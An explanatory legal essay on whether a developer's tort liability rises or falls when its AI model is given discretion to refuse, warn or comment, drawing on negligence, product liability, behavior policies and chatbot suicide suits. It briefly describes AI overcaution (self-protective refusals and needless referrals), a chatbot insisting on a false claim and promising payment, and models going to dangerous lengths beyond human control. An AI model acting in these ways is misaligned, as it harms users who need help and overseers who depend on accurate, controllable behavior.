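# Does Letting an AI Model Refuse, Warn and Use Judgment Raise or Lower Its Developer's Liability?

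## What discretion do developers give a model, and how can they be sued for it?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce text in reply to requests. Some requests carry risk, such as questions about medicines, weapons or suicide, and the company that trains a model, its developer, shapes how the model handles them. The developer can train the model to follow a fixed rule, treating every request of a certain kind the same way, or give it discretion to decide case by case. In the United States, a person injured by a model's answer, or by the lack of one, may sue the developer under tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury. Courts have not settled whether discretion makes such a suit easier or harder to win.

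A developer's model often reaches the injured person through another business, called a deployer. For example, a clinic might build a symptom checker on the model and offer it to patients. An injured patient may then have a claim against the clinic as well as the developer.

### What a model can do besides answer

Besides simply answering, a model can respond in four ways. It can refuse, with or without giving a reason. It can answer in part, perhaps referring the user to someone better placed to help. It can warn the user about a risk. It can also add a comment the user did not ask for, such as an opinion on the user's plan or a word of comfort. A single reply often combines several of these.

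Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight for an hour and asks whether he has indigestion. He may well have, but a heart attack can feel much the same, and delay can kill him. The model might refuse to answer, saying that it does not give medical advice. It might refer him to the emergency number without answering his question. It might warn and explain by asking about sweating, breathlessness or pain in the arm, telling him why those signs matter, and urging him to call for help. Or it might reassure him that indigestion is more likely and suggest an antacid.

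If he takes the antacid, goes back to bed and dies because the model gave him wrong information, lawyers would call this a harm of commission. It would be a harm of omission if the model refused to answer and he never learned that he was in danger. In tort cases, courts have traditionally been much more willing to award compensation for harms of commission.

A good fixed rule for this case is hard to write. A model that always refused would leave the man with the heart attack without help, while always sending the user to hospital would mean a needless trip for everyone with heartburn. Discretion allows the model to distinguish between the two conditions, but it may mistake one for the other.

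In practice, fixed rules and judgment differ only by degree. Developers instill both mainly by training. They show the model sample requests with good replies, then have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust it toward the answers that rate highly. A model taught a fixed rule this way follows it most of the time. A developer who wants something firmer can put a separate filter around the model. Law has a similar scale. A speed limit is a rule, a duty to drive carefully is a standard, and much of the law lies somewhere between. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany applies that scale to the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave.

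### What the behavior policies provide

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published a policy on how their models should behave. Anthropic gives its model the most discretion. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) compares Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to "exercise judgment based on experience rather than following rigid checklists". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models facing new situations must "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". Anthropic's only firm prohibitions are what it calls hard constraints, which The Decoder reports cover a small class of critical behaviors. Outside that class, Claude is supposed to weigh whether to refuse.

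Anthropic prefers judgment because it believes that teaching a model even a narrow habit often changes the model's broader understanding of itself. For example, a model trained to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even when this doesn't help the user, might generalize from the rule and come to put covering itself ahead of the user's needs. Doctors do the same when they order needless tests for fear of a lawsuit. A claimant's lawyer could quote Anthropic's comparison of Claude with senior professionals to argue that a court should judge Claude's answers as it would a professional's.

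*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's "formal framework for model behavior". In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow the instructions of users and deployers (whom the Model Spec calls "developers") except in "specific categories that require refusal or safe completion". A safe completion helps as far as it safely can, so it is often a partial answer. The categories exist because some requests, such as one for instructions on self-harm, create a conflict "between empowering the user and preventing harm". The categories determine when the model must hold back, but within a category the model still has to work out how much it can safely provide.

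On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its own MAI models. In *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, the consultant Hennis (2026) explains that the code ranks above the deployer's policies, which rank above the user's preferences. A model must fail at its task if success would mean a meaningful violation of the code. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company counts any violation as a failure because it wants to keep models under human control and stop them from going to dangerous lengths to finish a job. The draft is firmest on shutdown, oversight and permissions. It is much less settled on conversations like the one about chest pain, and Microsoft asked the public how a model should deal with a person in a sensitive state. Microsoft had not yet used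 the draft in training. It planned a revised version for late 2026, to guide the models it develops from 2027.

None of these documents is law. Microsoft expressly states in its draft that the ranking does not change duties under law or contract, and Hennis thinks this statement is decisive. He advises companies that buy AI services to treat the code as evidence, not as a control.

A claimant's lawyer would probably treat a behavior policy as evidence too. In most states, a company's own rules can help show a jury what precautions the company thought feasible, though they do not set the legal standard of care. If the model broke the policy, the lawyer will ask why training and testing did not prevent it; otherwise, the lawyer must attack the policy itself. A transcript plainly shows a breach of a rule like "always give the emergency number", but experts can disagree about whether a reply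 fell short of good judgment, which can help either side.

### Negligence

A person or company is liable for negligence if it owes someone reasonable care, fails to take it, and harms them as a result. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the usual elements as duty, breach, causation and injury. The claimant must show that each is more likely than not.

The first element of negligence is duty, which nobody disputes in most cases. Courts now tend to recognize a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. One exception is that a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger. A developer whose model reassured the man with chest pain arguably created a risk, but one whose model refused to discuss his symptoms will argue that it merely failed to rescue him. The claimant would then look for a basis for a duty to help, such as a statute, a special relationship, or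 an undertaking, which is help that the defendant began voluntarily and then had to carry out with care.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care, and the classic account of reasonable care is a comparison of costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbor while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who skips the precaution is careless if

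B < P × L

that is, if the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The court thought it fair to expect an attendant on board during the working hours of daylight.

Some invented figures show how this test affects discretion. If one chest-pain conversation in a thousand involves a heart attack that will kill the user at home but that a hospital would treat in time, and a death counts as a $5 million loss, the expected harm is $5,000 per conversation. Sending every user with chest pain to hospital would cost $2,000 each, in bills and lost sleep. Because that is less than the expected harm, a developer whose model gives no advice has been careless under this test.

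If the model instead asks a few questions and sends only one user in five, the cost falls to $400 per conversation. If the questions identify 90% of the real emergencies, they prevent $4,500 of expected harm. A fixed rule of sending everyone would cost another $1,600 and prevent only another $500 of harm, so reasonable care does not require it. But if the questions catch only half of the emergencies, the fixed rule would prevent another $2,500 of harm for the same $1,600, and leaving the decision to the model would be careless. On these figures, the model must catch at least 68% of emergencies for reliance on its judgment to be reasonable. A developer can estimate its model's rate by testing it before release, and a developer that never ran the test will have trouble explaining why it trusted the model's judgment.

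Judges usually tell jurors to ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done, and seldom give them an equation. Choi notes that this test is objective, so a developer cannot plead ignorance of a common technique. Following industry practice is no defense if the whole industry is lax, but a developer does not have to adopt research that is still new and unproven. Choi also thinks the test works badly where informed people are deeply divided, and judging by the three behavior policies, developers seem divided over how much discretion to give a model.

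In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers, while most other scholars have preferred different rules. He argues in part that negligence is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. In the example, those outsiders are the many users with heartburn who get a sensible answer and stay in bed.

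To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness, and that the link between them was not too remote. The man's family would have to prove that he would have gone to hospital if the model had urged it, and that treatment would have saved him. If his chance of survival was only 40% even with prompt care, the family would fail the ordinary test, although a number of states allow some recovery for a lost chance in medical malpractice.

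Choi is unpersuaded by the argument that a model's own decision breaks the chain of causation. He reasons that, however unpredictable the model, the developer chose to release a volatile system without proper controls, and the general kind of harm was foreseeable. If he is right, a developer that gives a model discretion cannot shift the blame onto it.

The last element is an actual injury, such as bodily harm or property damage. Courts are more reluctant to compensate for emotional distress alone or purely financial loss, so a suit over a bad answer about chest pain is more likely to succeed than one over a bad answer about shares.

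The court judges the people who built the model. A poor answer does not prove that they were careless, and the claimant may need their test results and internal messages to show that they were. Ramakrishnan proposes easing that burden by having courts let a case go to a jury without further evidence of breach if the model clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safe performance or behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Negligence law currently has no such rule for AI models.

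### Product liability and the professional standard

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for harm from a product that is defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. In a chest-pain suit, the claimant could argue that the model's discretion to reassure users is a design defect and that a fixed rule about emergencies would have been safer. Because the claim concerns the product rather than the company's behavior, in theory the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. But Choi observes that in practice reasonableness now governs most of the field, and the result often resembles a negligence case. Whether a chatbot is a product at all remains in dispute, partly because teams keep changing it after release.

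In negligence cases against doctors and lawyers, courts use a professional standard, which measures conduct against the profession's accepted practice instead of leaving the jury to decide what was reasonable. Choi suggests that this standard may suit AI, because methods are changing fast and experts disagree. He has the engineers in mind, so the relevant custom would be that of AI developers. The family of the man with chest pain would instead want what the model told him judged by the custom of doctors and nurses who assess patients. The two versions could give opposite results, since a reply that is normal for a chatbot might be alarming from a nurse.

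| Basis of the claim | What the court examines | Who sets the bar | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer's care in designing, training, testing and releasing the model | Usually a jury, by asking what a reasonably prudent developer would have done | Duty, breach, causation and injury |
| Product liability | The model itself, including its design and warnings | The judge or jury, under the state's test for a defect | That the model is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury |
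| Professional standard | Conduct, compared with accepted practice | The profession, mostly through expert witnesses | A professional's duty, a departure from accepted practice, causation and injury |

A claimant can usually plead more than one of these in the same suit.

### State law and unfinished cases

Most of this law is state law that judges developed case by case, and the elements of a claim vary by state. Legislatures can also add or remove claims. A developer normally offers the same model nationwide, so as many as fifty versions of the rules can apply to a single behavior policy.

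Few suits over chatbots have reached a final judgment. Ramakrishnan says courts have only started on the first major batch of tort suits about general-purpose models. In 2025, a federal court in Florida issued one of the earliest rulings when it decided the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. At that stage a judge assumes, without requiring proof, that the claimant's account is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. A federal ruling on Florida tort law also does not bind the California state courts, where the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* filed suit in August 2025.

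## Do courts treat a chatbot as a product or a service?

American trial courts disagree about whether apps are products, and no appeals court seems to have ruled on a chatbot yet. Berbari and Laws explain in a guide for AI businesses that courts in the past usually classed software and apps as services or information because software isn't tangible. Product liability covered only tangible goods, so a chatbot would have been a service. In the last few years, however, several judges have let product claims against apps, including one chatbot, go forward.

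*Built to Blame*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that the label determines whether lawyers argue about the chatbot's design and warnings or about the provider's care. The label can also change who is liable. If the man with chest pain got his advice from a clinic's symptom checker and a court treated it as a product, his family could in principle hold the clinic liable for a defect without showing that anyone there was careless, though many states protect sellers who merely passed a product on. A manufacturer also generally cannot use its terms of sale to escape liability for injuries from a new product, while a service provider can sometimes limit by contract what it owes.

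### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, given the cost and feasibility of a safer alternative. *The platform is the product*, an essay on SCOCAblog, explains that California recognizes both tests. Many other states require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, as the American Law Institute recommended in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law.

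The risk-utility test works much like negligence. Suppose a model misses a man's heart attack, and his family argues that a safer design would have followed a fixed rule of sending everyone with chest pain to hospital. That rule would have saved him. But on the invented figures used earlier, if the model catches 90% of emergencies, the extra hospital trips would cost more than the harm they prevent. The family would then lose under either test, even though the model's answer was wrong. If the model catches only half, the family would win under both.

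The burden of proof can differ. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A developer that never measured how many emergencies its model misses could hardly prove that.

The consumer expectations test could produce a different result. An ordinary user might expect any chatbot that discusses chest pain to send a person having a heart attack to hospital. A jury that agreed could find the design defective without weighing its risks against its benefits. Florida's supreme court kept this test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to require claimants to prove an alternative design. California allows the test only where jurors can judge a product's safety from everyday experience, and a developer would argue that they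 have little such experience with language models.

A developer that promotes its model's good judgment may raise the standard the model has to meet, because advertising affects what people expect. Lanphear, a defense lawyer at Reed Smith, notes that plaintiffs in the chatbot suits stress in their complaints that the company "marketed" its chatbot "as a product with built-in safeguards".

A manufacturing defect is the one kind of product claim in which the maker's care makes no difference. If a bottle leaves the factory cracked and injures someone, its maker is liable however good the inspections were. A claimant might argue that a chatbot has such a defect when it breaks its developer's policy in a single conversation. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone using a given version talks to the same trained model, and no copy has a flaw that the others lack. The argument is also stronger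 when the policy is a fixed rule, because a transcript can clearly show the model breaking it. If the policy leaves the model discretion, the developer can reply that judgment sometimes errs and that nothing departed from the intended design.

### The mushroom guide and the flight charts

Courts were distinguishing products from ideas before chatbots existed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, fallen critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. The physical book was a product, but their complaint was about the ideas in it, and the judges feared that strict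 liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. The negligence claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the authors' facts.

The same court had earlier treated flight charts as products. *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a plane crash on the approach to Las Vegas. Every figure on Jeppesen's chart was correct, but the chart showed the approach from above and from the side at different scales that looked the same, so a pilot glancing at it could misjudge the descent. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the government had written a faulty approach procedure. Jeppesen was still liable because it had turned the government's text into its own graphic tool.

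The judges in *Winter* reconciled these cases by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. They added that software might also count as a product, like the compass, if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce.

A chatbot can share features with both. An app that takes in symptoms and displays either "call an ambulance" or "stay home" is close to a chart, because people act on it at once and cannot check it. A chatbot that discusses the possible causes, with reasons and caveats, is more like the guide. On this reasoning, product liability is less likely to apply when a developer gives its model more room to explain and comment.

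But the reasons for not holding the publisher liable do not fit a developer well. Putnam distributed what someone else had written, whereas a developer trains the system that writes the answer. *Brocklesby* is arguably the closer precedent, since Jeppesen also reworked other people's text into something its customers would follow.

### What *Garcia* decided

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a page by one of the groups representing the family, calls it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. The suit included claims for negligence and for strict product liability based on defective design and failure to warn,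 among others. It also named Google as a defendant for allegedly helping to develop and finance the chatbot.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of these claims proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She held that Character.AI was a product for the product liability claims "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app. The holding did not cover claims arising from ideas or expressions within the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, by the law professor Goldman, reports that the design problems Conway cited included the lack of age checks and of ways to report trouble. Conway acknowledged that the alleged harm came from the conversations, but reasoned that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

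A Florida state court had already drawn this distinction in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) discuss. The court treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product because the claim concerned the app's design and not any idea expressed in it.

Because Judge Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, she did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

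The ruling matters to developers that supply models to other businesses. Judge Conway let the family argue that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make any company strictly liable for harm from a chatbot that someone else builds on its model. He thinks developers might respond by refusing to let outsiders build on their models. The holding may be narrower than he fears, because the family alleged that Google took a substantial part in the integration, and a developer that only rents out a model does not.

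Goldman also thinks there is no real line between the app and its expression, because nobody can discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. His objection is weakest for age checks, which work the same way whatever a character says. It is much stronger for discretion, because a model's tendency to reassure people with chest pain, for example, shows only in its words. *Garcia* does not settle whether a claim about that tendency concerns expression, as the developer will argue, or the training that produced the expression, as the family will argue.

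### The social media verdict and the newer chatbot suits

Judges in the social media cases have worked on this problem for longer, and Lanphear describes several approaches. In 2023, the federal judge handling the national litigation over young people's social media use compared individual features, such as parental controls, with tangible things and let some design claims proceed on that basis. In 2024, a Florida federal court instead considered the dating app Grindr as a whole and found it was a product, partly because the company had designed it and marketed it to a mass public. Other courts allow claims about how a medium works but dismiss claims about its content. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes *Garcia* as extending the design-centered reasoning of the social media litigation to chatbots.

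Carolyn Kuhl, the Los Angeles judge hearing the California state cases, declined to treat social media platforms as products. According to SCOCAblog, the court dismissed all four product liability claims in *K.G.M. v. Meta* because the platforms are intangible. It also thought that neither test for design defects would work because everyone uses the platforms differently. In the court's view, product law had developed to solve other problems, and applying it here would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The court considered negligence more adaptable.

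The claimant won anyway, when jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent on March 25, 2026 (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Under the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), jurors had to decide whether YouTube had been negligent "in the design or operation" of its platform. They awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). Judge Kuhl refused a new trial on June 9 (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026), and both companies plan to appeal.

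A developer that persuades a court to call its chatbot a service may therefore gain less than it hopes. A jury can still hear evidence about how the company designed the chatbot and what safer design it did not adopt. If the verdict stands, it will give claimants a way to challenge a chatbot's design without showing that the chatbot is a product.

Google has nevertheless raised that argument for chatbots. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father sued for wrongful death in a California federal court in March 2026 over his son's suicide. Google argued in a May 15 motion to dismiss that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The court does not seem to have published a ruling on the motion yet. If the court agreed with Google, developers would have a reason to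 let a model use discretion, because replies that vary with the user would be harder to attack as a product than a uniform refusal.

The main group of suits against OpenAI has not reached the question either. On February 3, 2026, a California judge brought several of them together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). That title reflects the claimants' allegations and is not a ruling on ChatGPT's status. The proceeding later included a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after conversations with the chatbot, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the claimants' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

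### Is the model's judgment a service or part of the design?

A model with discretion offers something like the individual attention people want from an adviser. It reads a person's symptoms, asks questions and gives an answer that it might give nobody else. Lanphear suggests that developers of health tools will defend themselves on this ground. A system that reviews someone's records and advises on whether to seek care is more like a telephone triage line than a manufactured device, so the alleged fault lies in the advice and strict liability is a poor fit.

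However, the developer decided once how much latitude the model would have, trained and tested it in advance, and released the same version to millions of people. A SCOCAblog essay makes a similar point about social media feeds, which run on one piece of software even though they show everyone different posts. It compares them to a hammer, which is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. The essay adds that replacing human discretion with an engineered, mass-distributed system is typical of a product, and gives an AI medical app as an example.

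Uniformity alone does not determine whether something is a product or a service. A company that runs a telephone nurse line may train all its nurses from one manual, but their advice would not be considered a product. Each nurse can choose to depart from the manual, and a patient can sue the nurse for malpractice over that choice. A chatbot user has no such person to sue. The people who trained, tested and released the model made the choices that led to the bad answer before the conversation began, as product designers usually do.

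The comparison with social media is of limited help to claimants. Endless scrolling and automatic play work the same way whatever is on the screen, so a court can judge them without reading any posts, whereas it has to read a model's replies to judge the model's discretion. Claimants can partly overcome this difficulty by suing over a pattern. If tests show that the model misses half of the heart attacks that users describe to it, the failure lies in the trained system, and the transcript of a user who died is one example of it. A family with only that transcript has a weaker design claim, because any adviser, human or artificial, sometimes gets a case wrong.

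A developer's behavior policies may help a claimant turn a complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design. Anthropic's constitution records the choice to rely on judgment. The claimant can identify that choice as the design and a fixed rule as the reasonable alternative, but would still have to prove that the rule would have been better overall.

Treating the model's latitude as part of its design seems the better view, although a judge who strictly follows the distinction in *Garcia* could reject it. Under that view, developers would still have a substantial defense, because the risk-utility test would let them point to everyone the model's flexibility had helped.

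Courts need not give the same answer for every use of AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and legislation should each govern different applications or types of harm. They think some scholars have given up because of the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how a system reached a result, and that others have dealt with each new harm piecemeal. Sharkey's earlier paper, *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), used approved medical products as a model because regulators and courts learn from each other's findings about them.

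This approach has some advantages for chatbots. A symptom checker sold for one purpose could reasonably fall under product liability, while a general chatbot's advice about a quarrel with a neighbor could fall under negligence. Some harms, such as defamation, already have their own law. Claims Journal (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly made. The court can resolve that claim without deciding whether Bard is a product.

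Applying different regimes to a general-purpose model would be difficult because it may discuss a user's medicines, lease and loneliness in the same hour. Its developer would have to satisfy several regimes with a single behavior policy, and the parties would dispute which regime covered which reply. Abraham and Sharkey themselves say the critical question is whether tort law can apply such different approaches to what looks like one subject. Ramakrishnan avoids the problem by relying mainly on negligence, which he values for its generality and flexibility. Judge Kuhl's court had preferred negligence for much the same reason.

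### What legislatures and foreign courts have chosen

A legislature can decide by statute whether a chatbot is a product or a service. In the United States, the main proposal is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). If enacted, it would end the argument that a chatbot provides only a service, and Google's point about changing outputs would become an argument about whether the design was defective.

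Under the bill, injured people, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General could sue under federal law within four years. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorized changes, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The bill would also cover harm that occurred before its enactment if the suit was filed afterwards. Claimants would still have to prove their case on the balance of probabilities. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, notes that a court could infer a defect from some incidents, and that developers could not easily argue that a danger was obvious to a user under 18.

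The bill has made little progress. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, signed on in March 2026, but its last recorded action is its referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

A Chinese court reached the opposite conclusion. In June 2025, a man asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and invited him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there and lost. Song and Wang date the decision to December 2025, while the lawyer Ivy Liang dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

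According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, the court had to decide whether the promise bound the company, whether ordinary fault or strict product liability applied, and whether the company had taken enough care. It held that the chatbot had no authority to make promises for its developer. It also classed the chatbot's output as a service, so a user must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* reports that the judges worried that strict liability could hold back innovation.

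The court found that the developer had done enough by using the accuracy measures common in the industry and reminding users that answers might be wrong. American courts might require more, since a whole industry can be careless. The facts were also unusually favorable to the developer because the man had lost little or nothing. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a Chinese court would rule on a death.

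The European Union has chosen product liability in its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. Article 4 expressly defines software as a product, and the explanatory recitals extend this to software used over the internet and name the providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person may expect or that the law requires, and the claimant does not have to prove fault. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

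But the directive does not make companies liable for every false statement. Under one recital, information is not a product, so product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled similarly under the previous directive in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper column had recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and leaving it on for two to five hours, instead of minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and was unrelated to the printed paper.

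A developer will cite the horseradish case if its chatbot gives equally bad advice. The claimant can answer that a wrong number doesn't make the newspaper itself less safe, whereas a chatbot's software is meant to compose answers, so a model that regularly tells people to ignore heart attacks is working badly as software. The directive's reference to e-books suggests that its drafters had finished works in mind, which differ from a reply that a program writes for one user. A national court hearing such a case will probably have to ask the Court of Justice whether the reply is information or part of how a product performs.

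## Can a model's use of judgment bring its developer under a professional standard?

A court that treats a chatbot as a service still has to decide how good the service must be. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the accepted practice of their profession. A model that assesses someone's symptoms or drafts their court papers does work that people normally need a license to do, but no American court seems to have applied the professional standard to a chatbot's developer yet.

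A court that held a developer to a professional standard would have to choose between the customs of AI engineers and those of the doctors or lawyers whose work the model does. The choice matters because engineers can follow all the customs of their field and still release a model that gives bad medical advice.

### How malpractice law judges a professional

Jurors in an ordinary negligence case can find that a whole industry is careless, but *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) explains that in a malpractice case they may decide only whether the defendant departed from the profession's customs. The claimant normally has to show that the professional had taken them on as a patient or client. An expert then tells the jury what accepted practice was and how the defendant fell short of it, unless the defendant made a mistake that any layperson would recognize, such as operating on the wrong leg. Many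 states also require a member of the profession to certify that the claim has merit before a court will hear it.

If a profession is divided, courts judge a practitioner by the standards of their own school of thought, as long as at least a respectable minority of the profession supports it. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary, explains in its comments on section 299A that courts do this because they cannot settle technical questions on which experts reasonably disagree.

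Section 299A applies to trades such as plumbing as well as professions such as surgery. It requires the "skill and knowledge normally possessed by members of that profession or trade", unless the person claims to have more or less. A family doctor who claims to be a heart specialist must use the skill and knowledge of a heart specialist.

Someone without a license can also come under the standard. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor who had no license to practice medicine treated a woman who then became paralyzed. New York's highest court held that the missing license did not prove negligence. But because he had offered treatment, he had to meet the standards of those who could lawfully give it. (New York's legislature later made unlicensed medical practice evidence of negligence in itself.)

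Choi stresses that the professional standard can be stricter or more lenient than ordinary care, because a profession may expect more or less of its members than a jury would. But it is often easier on a defendant than product liability, as two New Jersey cases show. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), a needle with a hidden flaw broke in a patient's jaw, and the court refused to hold the dentist strictly liable. In *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969), a permanent-wave lotion injured a customer at a beauty parlor, and the state's supreme court let her sue the parlor without proving carelessness. The court said doctors and dentists were different because the public's health depends on their services.

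The same difference would apply to a developer. In a design defect case, a claimant can propose a safer design that no competitor has adopted, but under the professional standard, evidence that no competent engineer used such a design would usually defeat the claim.

The standard also has disadvantages for a defendant. Choi notes that professionals cannot waive malpractice liability by contract. A developer might also lack the protections that legislatures wrote for doctors. For example, California's cap on damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases covers only licensed health care providers and institutions.

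Courts occasionally override a profession's customs, too. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors had followed the usual practice of not testing patients under 40 for glaucoma. Washington's supreme court held them negligent anyway, because the test was cheap and harmless and would have saved the patient's sight.

### Are AI engineers a profession?

Choi says courts defer to an occupation when its science is too uncertain to apply without personal judgment, when bad results follow even from competent work, and when society needs the service anyway. He argues that degrees, licenses and prestige do not legally make an occupation a profession. Malpractice doctrine developed when medicine and law had little prestige and much infighting. Jurors who see only a dead patient or a lost case are too quick to blame the practitioner. Deference protects practitioners from that blame while still letting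 courts punish incompetence.

AI engineering partly fits this description. Engineers choose the learning algorithm, training settings and data, and training then produces the model largely by itself. Choi says engineers make many of these choices by trial and error, because nobody has a good theory of why some work better than others. Errors are also inevitable, since a model only approximates the world. But engineers can measure a model's errors more easily than those of conventional software, so experts may come to agree on baseline standards. If they do, Choi thinks the ordinary standard of reasonable care would be enough.

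Developers disagree about how much discretion to give a model. Anthropic relies heavily on the model's judgment, while Microsoft's draft code puts more weight on control. If courts treated engineers as professionals, a developer could defend either approach as a recognized school of thought. A family suing the developer on the ground that a fixed rule would have been safer could then lose without the jury comparing the two designs.

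That result would be hard to justify while so few companies build the leading models, because one company's policy could count as a school of thought. Claimants would also struggle to find experts. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent groups that test models, and that these groups depend on the developers for access. He is writing about negligence, where expert evidence is useful, and the problem would be worse under a professional standard, which normally requires it.

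Choi does not recommend the professional standard for AI engineers yet, because he doubts that society needs their services the way it needs medicine. He compares AI to early aviation. In 1938, the first Restatement of Torts classed flying as an "ultrahazardous" activity, partly because it was not yet a common or essential means of transport. People who flew aircraft had to pay for the harm they caused even if they had been careful. Choi favors similar strict liability for AI in the short term. Once AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would apply the professional standard to work that still depends on contested judgment, and the ordinary negligence standard to the rest.

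Choi's premise that AI services are not essential has weakened since 2024. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. Heavy use does not prove that a service is essential, and Choi's comparison is with services whose absence causes acute hardship. But someone who cannot afford a lawyer could plausibly say that losing access to a chatbot would be a hardship. If courts agreed, Choi's reasoning would give them less reason to impose strict liability, which would help developers.

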